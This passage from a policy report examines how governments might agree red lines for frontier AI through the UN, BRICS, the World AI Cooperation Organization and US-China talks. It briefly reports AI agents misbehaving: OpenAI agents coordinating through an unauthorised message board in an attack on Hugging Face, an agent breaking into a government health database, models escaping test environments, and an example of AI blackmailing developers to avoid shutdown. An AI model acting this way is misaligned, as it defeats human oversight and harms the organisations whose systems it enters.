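He is right that governments do not have to wait for a treaty, and neither declaration requires them to. But existing law is less suitable than he suggests. Hacking laws usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to break into another organisation. The AI Act may not cover a model that is still in testing. It usually caps fines for breaching the duties on general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover, so only a company with a turnover of more than €33 billion could be fined €1 billion. The Act does not provide for prison sentences.

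Outside Europe, most of the seven also have much less law to enforce. Under Spielkamp's proposal, Japan, India, Brazil and Mexico would have to either rely on the EU and the United States to discipline the developers or pass the laws they have so far avoided.

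## The United Nations talks on AI

All seven governments already have a place in the United Nations' talks on AI and don't need a host to invite them. The EU sits in the General Assembly as an observer that can speak but not vote, while each of its 27 member states has a vote. By early December 2026, the UN had a forum and a scientific panel for AI, and two of its most senior officials had called for firm limits, but UN member states had not agreed on any red line for frontier models.

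### What the Dialogue and the panel may do

The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 with a single resolution, which it adopted without a vote. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its mandate, quoted in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and then wrote a summary of the discussion.

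The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised the Dialogue. The Assembly has not authorised a third session, as Tanner and colleagues point out. Before the review, the co-chairs are supposed to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments could mention red lines there, but only in wording that all of them accept.

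The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year mandate. It summarises research once a year for the Dialogue, and the resolution requires its report to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

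The panel had reason to avoid telling governments which models to forbid, because its opponents could then have dismissed the science along with the advice. The United States had already voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. But the panel's caution leaves nobody at the UN responsible for proposing where to set limits. Bengio was freer when he spoke for himself, and at the Security Council in September he called for frontier AI to be licensed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

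The panel could still help negotiators without recommending anything, for example by reporting which dangerous capabilities can be measured reliably. It also publishes short briefs between its annual reports. One, published as the Assembly opened in September, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board during the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Why governments put capacity first

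Before the Geneva session, the organisers consulted governments and other groups for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, data, skills and institutions. Most of the other groups ranked safety first.

Many ministers in Geneva explained why. According to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Indonesia's minister described her country's principle as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister complained that countries like his lack the scale of richer ones but have to meet the same high standards. Most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier AI developer, and for many of them, poor access to electricity and the internet is a more immediate problem than losing control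 of AI models.

This ranking is less of an obstacle to red lines than it looks. A red line based on what frontier models can do would place almost no burden on Malawi or Indonesia, because neither has a company that would have to obey it. Their governments might support one in exchange for computing power or trained evaluators. But the Dialogue has only two days a year and every country is entitled to speak, so it could spend its time discussing that exchange and never get to the red line. In Geneva, the chairs ended the governments' segment before everyone on the list had spoken.

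The co-chairs' summary reflects the governments' order of priorities. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at 163 national delegations and more than 60 ministers. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise, provided countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
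- Persistent divides in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four is a prohibition, and none mentions weapons or loss of control. The third comes closest to setting a limit, and most of the seven already have their own bans on that subject.

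### What the seven asked for

| Government | Occasion in 2026 | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Geneva, July | Governance based on evidence; a lasting commitment that AI will serve all of humanity |
| India | Geneva, July | Human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse; closing the capacity gaps of poorer countries first |
| China | Security Council, September | A global system based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency responses; open-source cooperation |
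| United States, for comparison | Both | No global governance; national institutions and voluntary cooperation with companies |

The EU has more AI bans in law than any of the other six, but it did not ask anyone to adopt them. Roberto Viola of the European Commission told the Geneva meeting that European law intervenes only when a risk is "too high or unacceptable", and he offered to share the EU's experience. India's minister of state, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", though its mandate does not give it that role. Bahrain went further than either, reporting that it was leading exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty.

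The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on those risks, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired the meeting, argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

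Of the seven, only China had its own seat on the Council in 2026, though France and three other EU member states also had seats. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global governance system "based on consensus" as soon as possible, according to the Russian news site CNews. He also told technology giants to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In much of the rest of his speech, he attacked exclusive technology blocs, a criticism aimed at the United States.

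China has asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for states to decide by consensus. Under consensus, any state can block a rule, including the United States and China. Beijing can therefore support global governance in general with little risk of having to accept a limit on its own developers. Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported that Russia also insisted on consensus and on leaving controls to each state.

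The most specific proposal for a ban came from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a prohibition on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This red line would be use-based, so it would require little of Anthropic. But Amodei also wanted systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify their capabilities, which would place more of the burden on developers.

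Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also expected to speak, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Xinhua's Chinese-language account lists only Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face as invited speakers. If that list is complete, the Council heard from no developer based in any of the seven jurisdictions.

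South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an earlier Council debate on AI in September 2025, according to UN records. Brazil, Japan, China and India take part in a global network for AI capacity-building, and Senegal spoke for the network in Geneva. Brazil and Mexico have been most specific about autonomous weapons, on which they want binding rules.

### Calls for limits from UN officials

In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, published as *HRC63* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to "come together around agreed red lines". "Red lines" is also the campaigners' term. He also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He did not list the red lines, but he gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its test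 environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

His choice of countries matters for the seven because several of them make things that AI developers need. South Korean companies produce most of the specialised memory in AI chips, Japan supplies materials and equipment for making chips, and the Netherlands has ASML. These governments could, in principle, allow exports only to buyers who respect a red line. This would affect a laboratory in California before it trained a model, which rules about selling to their own citizens cannot do. But their companies would lose sales, and Washington could retaliate.

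A week later, Türk wrote to states and AI developers asking them to work out a roadmap for governing frontier models through multilateral forums, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. He cannot convene negotiations himself. His office can investigate and advise, but it depends on governments to act.

At the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He wanted countries to have ways to evaluate powerful systems independently and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include "common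 baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A baseline could become a red line if governments banned models that fall below it, but Guterres did not ask for that. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. The Dialogue meets only once before then.

The Barbados summit was a meeting on AI safety, but it soon turned to capacity. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, apparently the September declaration led by Finland and Norway. But the summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of the processors that run AI, to give every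 country a basic level of computing power.

### How the talks on military AI stalled

The Dialogue and the scientific panel cover only civilian AI. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states could hold up the talks in November. Meanwhile, the weapons have reached the battlefield. Türk cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones killed three Ukrainians in August, and that Ukraine had tested such weapons too.

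Supporters of a treaty have tried to bypass the deadlock by going to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Mexico and the EU's member states supported it. China abstained. India voted against, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali, because it wanted to keep the subject in the Geneva talks. The resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. In late 2025 the United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, joined Russia in opposing a later resolution, which still passed with more than 150 votes.

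Fu told the Council in September that humans must always keep the final decision over military AI, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but the definition it proposed that year covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A state could escape such a ban by fitting an off switch. A red line on loss of control would have the same weakness if it applied only to systems that are impossible to shut down.

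Governments have also held summits outside the UN, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The text at the February 2026 summit in Spain had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information on national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

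South Korea, Germany, France and the Netherlands signed the declaration, but China did not, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The newspaper's partial list of major signatories does not include Japan, India, Brazil or Mexico. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries carry on. Support also fell because tension between the United States and Europe made some countries reluctant to sign anything.

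Agreement on civilian AI may be somewhat easier, because governments have fewer secrets to protect and companies want common rules more than armies do. But the governments that fear losing a military race also regard frontier models as a military asset, so they may resist limits on those models too.

### Consensus or a vote

The General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions by consensus, which means that no state asks for a vote. To get consensus, drafters have to remove or soften whatever a determined government rejects. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution that calls on states not to use AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law. On paper this is a use-based red line, and all seven governments accepted it. But the resolution does not name any systems or specify who decides whether one complies, so the EU and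 China could both accept it while disagreeing about police surveillance in Xinjiang.

If someone asks for a vote, each state gets one vote. Recommendations on peace and security and other important questions pass if at least two-thirds of the yes and no votes are yes, and most others need a simple majority. Voting lets sponsors keep a sentence that a minority rejects. The seven have 33 votes, counting the EU's 27 members, so they would need many allies among the countries that ranked capacity-building first.

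A majority in the Assembly can:

- open negotiations on a treaty and give them a chair, a timetable and a budget
- create a UN body, or appoint its members, as it did for the scientific panel
- adopt the text of a treaty and open it for signature

The first of these would fix the problem that made the Seoul promise fail, which was that nobody had the job of drafting. But a majority vote cannot oblige a government to regulate its companies, because resolutions of this kind are recommendations. States would still have to ratify any treaty.

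The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, shows that a vote can get a treaty past a few opponents but has limits. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Japan, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and the EU's member states voted for it, while China and India abstained. The treaty entered into force in 2014. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and the text still contained the compromises that negotiators had made in the hope of consensus.

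The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose legal obligations on every state. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, and it could in theory extend that order to AI models that help to make such weapons. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

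That leaves a vote in the General Assembly as the UN's most realistic way around American opposition. For the seven to use it together, China would have to give up its demand for consensus, and India would have to accept the kind of vote on AI models that it opposed on autonomous weapons in 2023.

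## BRICS and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China also discusses AI with other large developing countries in two smaller forums. BRICS is a group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, whose leaders held their first summit in 2009. South Africa and other countries have since joined. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, which China and 28 other countries founded in July 2026. Of the seven governments, Brazil, China and India belong to BRICS, but only Brazil and China signed the WAICO agreement that month. Both forums put development first, so their members would probably agree to red lines only in exchange for better access to AI.

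### What the BRICS leaders agreed in Rio

BRICS has no founding treaty, and its leaders decide by consensus. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI, which mentions risks but contains no prohibitions. They wanted the United Nations at the centre of that governance, better access to the technology for developing countries, and respect for "digital sovereignty", meaning each country's right to make its own rules. They also called for protection against unauthorised use of data and for fair payment, similar to the copyright clause in Brazil's AI bill.

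Brazil, India and China can all support a UN-led process without agreeing on how it should decide. Brazil wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, while India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on them and China abstained.

Sovereignty is the more serious difficulty for a red line. In a position paper on cyber governance dated 23 July 2026, China wrote that countries "all have the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology (quoted in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). Taken literally, that means no foreign body could order a developer to stop. But a state can also use its sovereignty to accept a limit, as China did when it joined a treaty that lets international inspectors into its chemical plants. Beijing's wording therefore rules out only limits that others impose, so China could still accept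 a red line it helps to write.

### From Li Qiang's proposal to 38 signatures

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025). President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific economies in South Korea that autumn, and by June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that no country had formally announced it would join before the signing.

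Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among them, as well as Russia, Serbia and Brazil. The full list, which the Russian news site 360.ru published, does not include India, Japan, Mexico, South Korea or any EU member state.

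Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The two lists together include 37 of the 38 founding members that China now counts. Serbia and Georgia are candidates to join the EU and would eventually have to adopt its AI law.

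China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported, and the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to do so. Russia has accepted it too. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but Russia's own acceptance took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia. Brazil has signed but is not yet bound, because its Congress has to approve treaties. Congress has also kept the country's AI bill waiting since 2025.

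### What the agreement contains

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and keeping AI development on a "beneficial, safe and fair" course. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The objectives include safe and trustworthy AI and wider access. Neither summary contains a prohibition, a capability threshold or a duty on developers.

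The organisation's standards function could matter most for red lines. A standard can describe how to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, and a later agreement could forbid the release of models that fail the test. Chinese institutions have already begun to seek partners for such work. Tanner and colleagues report that at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models.

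The agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the Council takes the decisions and elects its chairperson at an annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Secretariat carries out the decisions. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the Council may also grant observer status. This might let a hesitant government follow the work without joining.

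The organisation's voting rules and funding are much less clear. China's official summary includes neither a voting rule nor a budget, and Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, observed that little was known about how the organisation would work or who would fund it. Without those details, nobody can judge the promise of an equal voice. China could block any safety standard if the Council decides by consensus. Under majority voting, 37 countries could in principle outvote China, but it would still have a great deal of influence over the agenda if it paid most of the costs.

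India's record suggests that these details matter more to it than whether China leads. It helped found the BRICS countries' New Development Bank, which is also based in Shanghai. The bank's five founders subscribed equal shares, and none has a veto. India is also the second-largest shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, even though China holds enough votes there to block major decisions. In both banks, India knew in advance what share of the votes its money would buy.

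### China's case and those who stayed out

Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the launch, as telling the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, Xi pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. The article says he also pledged centres for applying AI with the members of BRICS and of regional groups in Asia and Africa. Chinese companies also publish low-cost open-weight models.

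The training pledge is small. If the other 37 founding members split all the places equally, each would get about 27 a year. The open-weight models are more valuable, particularly to countries that worry about losing access to American ones. In June 2026, a month before the signing in Shanghai, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the US or China later restricts access.

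The five governments that did not sign have given little explanation. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, suggests security concerns and India's alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India risks isolation because many BRICS members joined WAICO while India was preparing to host the group's summit. India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, in February, and the EU joined it in June. An analysis published by Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service attributes the EU's absence from WAICO to the bloc's binding AI Act, an approach the analysis considers unlikely to be compatible with the new organisation.

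That argument is weaker than it looks, because nothing in the published summaries would require the EU to relax its law, and European and Chinese rules already overlap on sexual deepfakes and the labelling of AI output. A more likely obstacle is political, since by joining, the EU would support an institution whose rules China drafted and whose headquarters China chose.

### Distrust among the seven

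The quarrels predate WAICO and mostly concern territory, trade and data. In June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, calling them a threat to its sovereignty and security. Relations have since improved, and Xi and Prime Minister Narendra Modi met in China in August 2025, but India has kept TikTok blocked.

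Japan's 2022 national security strategy calls China the country's greatest strategic challenge. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law might allow its forces to fight. China responded with economic pressure, and in January 2026 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japan's military.

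The EU has described China as a partner, a competitor and a "systemic rival" since 2019. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing DeepSeek's app from their German stores, because the company had not shown that users' data was safe from the Chinese authorities. South Korea had suspended new downloads of the app that February, and its privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent.

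Another grievance, over China's export controls, would do the most harm to a deal that offered access to computing power or AI models in exchange for safety limits. In April 2025, during a trade conflict with the United States, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in India, Japan and Europe ran short, though none of their governments had started the conflict. Any of those governments would now ask whether China would keep providing the access it had promised during its next dispute, and China can ask the same about American chips.

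Distrust is a smaller obstacle for some red lines than for others, though. An Indian or Japanese laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether it helps with weapons, so it does not have to rely on the developer's word. Closed models and models still in training cannot be checked this way, so an agreement on those would need inspectors or shared test results. The rivals among the seven could therefore start with open-weight models, but developers would have to give each model to foreign testers some weeks before release, because testing it afterward would be too late to prevent the harm.

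### Could access pay for safety limits?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a precedent for offering countries technology in exchange for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar agreement on AI would give countries computing power, training and models if they accepted limits on dangerous systems.

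But most of WAICO's members have no frontier developer, so they would be promising to give up something they do not have. By contrast, the fund that helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty paid for countries to replace chemicals that their factories were using. In the AI exchange, China would be the main supplier of the benefits, and its companies would also be the ones that had to obey the limits. Beijing would in effect bear both burdens without compensation, unless it valued what the others could give in return.

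The 36 WAICO members other than China and Brazil could help in three ways. First, they could offer political support. Together with the seven, which have 33 votes, they would have 69 votes in the UN General Assembly, where 97 make a majority if every state votes. Second, they could close their markets to any model that had not passed an agreed test, whichever country it came from. Third, as they acquire data centres, they could make sure that nobody uses them to train a prohibited model or remove a model's safeguards. This last promise will matter more as computing power spreads, and it is easier to obtain before the data centres are in place.

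How well a condition would hold depends on the kind of access.

| What a country receives | Can the supplier take it back? | Condition it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | Only future ones | Some places go to people who will test models |
| Computing power in a data centre the supplier runs | Yes, at once | No training above a set threshold; no retraining to remove safeguards |
| Chips installed in the country | Hardly | Inspections and a register of large training runs |
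| Open-weight models | No | Tests before release |

Open-weight models are the most attractive part of China's offer, but they are a poor reward for good behaviour because China cannot withdraw them from a country that breaks its promise, or deny them to one that never made any. Releasing a dangerous model would also breach the limit itself. A workable exchange would have to treat models differently according to their capabilities. Developers could publish the weights of models below an agreed threshold, and offer those above it only through servers they control. China would give up part of an industrial policy that has won it users abroad, and recipients would lose the independence that made open weights appealing.

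Computing power is the better instrument because the supplier can switch it off, but that is also why India or Japan would not want to depend on China for it. China also has far less of it than the United States, so it has little to spare. The EU, Japan and South Korea could contribute, which would make the exchange less dependent on one supplier, but none of them belongs to BRICS or the World AI Cooperation Organization.

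India would probably also object to an AI agreement that restricted what newcomers may build while Chinese and American laboratories carried on. It considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never joined, discriminatory in a similar way because five states were allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. The AI limits would have to apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba as strictly as to any Indian company, and India would want evidence that they did.

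Some evidence suggests that countries interested in access will also support limits. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and September's Call for Control, which includes capability thresholds. Signing required little of them, but these governments evidently saw no contradiction in doing both. They may come under pressure to choose sides for other reasons. In August, the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese and the American camp.

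A development-first exchange could plausibly include a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and conditions on shared data centres. It is much less likely to include a limit on what Chinese laboratories may train or publish, at least inside WAICO, where China is the host and the other members want its models. The seven would do better to set up a separate fund with published voting shares, as India and China did for the New Development Bank, and to spend part of the money on testers whom no single member employs. Mexico, which belongs to neither BRICS nor WAICO, could then take part on the same terms as the others.

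## United States opposition, its own coalition and its talks with China

The United States opposes international regulation of AI, yet it has begun to negotiate limits with China. Most frontier developers are American, so a red line that Washington rejects would not bind most of the companies able to cross it. Washington could also penalise the seven governments for such an agreement, since most of them depend on the United States for advanced chips, export markets or defence.

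### What Washington objects to

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the United Nations in September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. President Donald Trump took the same position in Shenzhen in November 2026. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

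Trump's main argument is that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead. In September 2026 he put the American lead at a year or more and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate of about seven months. If that is more accurate, the United States has less room to slow down alone and more to gain from a limit that also binds China.

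Kratsios objected to who would make the rules, not to every possible rule. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which is entirely voluntary, and Trump proposed at the UN in 2025 using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons. A red line that each government enforces at home might therefore meet less US resistance than an international agency with inspectors. It might still meet considerable resistance, since Washington also rejected the French plan for a G7 testing group, which would have had no power over anyone.

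The administration's vocabulary is a smaller problem. Under an executive order, government documents now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers and campaigners normally use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people, so an American official could read a proposed ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI.

### Voluntary controls at home

The executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 creates a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for this access beyond identifying covered models. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives only a consultative role to the national standards institute, which houses the government's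 AI testing centre. The centre has its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

American officials can thus examine unreleased models that most other governments never see. But a developer may refuse, and the order gives officials no power to stop a release if they find something dangerous.

Washington does restrict AI companies when it thinks national security requires it. In the same month it applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company could lose government business, for example, for holding to its own red line against autonomous weapons.

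On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted.

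Officials and the companies added deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One set of controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a description that fits the July escapes fairly well.

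The accord improves on the Paris Call by setting deadlines, but it is weaker than the companies' Seoul commitments in that it names no point at which a company would have to stop. The seven could still use it. If American developers are going to pay for audits anyway, the EU or India could require the auditor's report before a model goes on sale, without Washington's agreement. How far they could rely on the report would depend on the auditor's independence.

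### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The group's declaration is not binding. Ten partners joined around the time of its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24.

Four of the seven belong to the US coalition. Japan and South Korea signed at the start, India joined in February 2026, and the EU joined in June together with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. China is not a member, and much of the coalition's purpose is to reduce dependence on it. Brazil and Mexico were not among the founders or the ten that joined in June.

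Also at the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

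Members of the US coalition can still regulate AI. The EU joined and kept its requirements for frontier models. But four of the seven would be working with Washington to rely less on China while working with China to test dangerous models. Washington could object to this, even though it is doing much the same. In August it was drafting a letter telling countries to choose a camp, which suggests that it might.

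Pax Silica may also produce supply-chain records that a later treaty would need. The State Department is offering between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects to build a platform that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. Panama's ports will try it first. Anyone who wanted to verify a limit on AI training would have to know where the chips are, and these records would help. But Washington is paying for the platform, so the seven could not count on its data for an agreement that Washington opposed.

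### Trade pressure over digital rules

Since 2025 the United States has used tariffs, or the prospect of them, to try to change other countries' digital rules. Several disputes involved network fees, which telecoms operators would charge large content companies such as Netflix.

| Government | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU | In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries with digital taxes or platform laws. In December, after the EU fined X €120 million, his trade representative threatened European service companies. | Promised in August 2025 not to introduce network fees; kept its platform laws |
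| South Korea | Tariff talks during 2025 | Promised in November 2025 that platform rules and network fees would not discriminate against American companies |
| Brazil | Tariffs of 50% on many goods from August 2025, partly over court orders against American social media, and an investigation into its digital trade rules | Passed a law on children's safety online that September; the lower house approved the main text of a competition bill for large technology companies in December 2026 |
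| India | Tariff talks during 2025 | Dropped a 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, but faced 50% tariffs by the end of August, partly because it bought Russian oil |

Washington got most of its concessions on taxes and fees. It did not stop the EU's obligations for frontier models or South Korea's AI Basic Act from taking effect. Brazil conceded little on digital policy despite facing some of the highest US tariffs of any country. India gave up its digital tax early and did not get lasting protection in return.

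None of these disputes concerned a ban on dangerous AI, so they are an imperfect guide. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would cost American companies much less than a digital tax, and some of their executives have asked for rules. But the closest precedent for keeping a leading American model off the market is probably the EU's fine on X, which drew a US threat within two weeks.

Washington has also lost its quickest way to impose tariffs. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs on Brazil does not authorise tariffs. Other trade laws remain, but they generally require an investigation first or allow only temporary tariffs. Mexico would still have the most to fear, because it sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States.

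### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before Trump returned to office. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as a mismatch. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026.

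| Meeting | What they agreed on AI | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold talks between the two governments | Subjects and dates |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting incidents | When the channel opens, what counts as an incident, what each side must disclose |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" on AI | A written text, definitions, monitoring, a timetable |

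Trump's position changed between the last two meetings. On 24 September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application.

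The incident channel is only slightly more definite. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, pointed out that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

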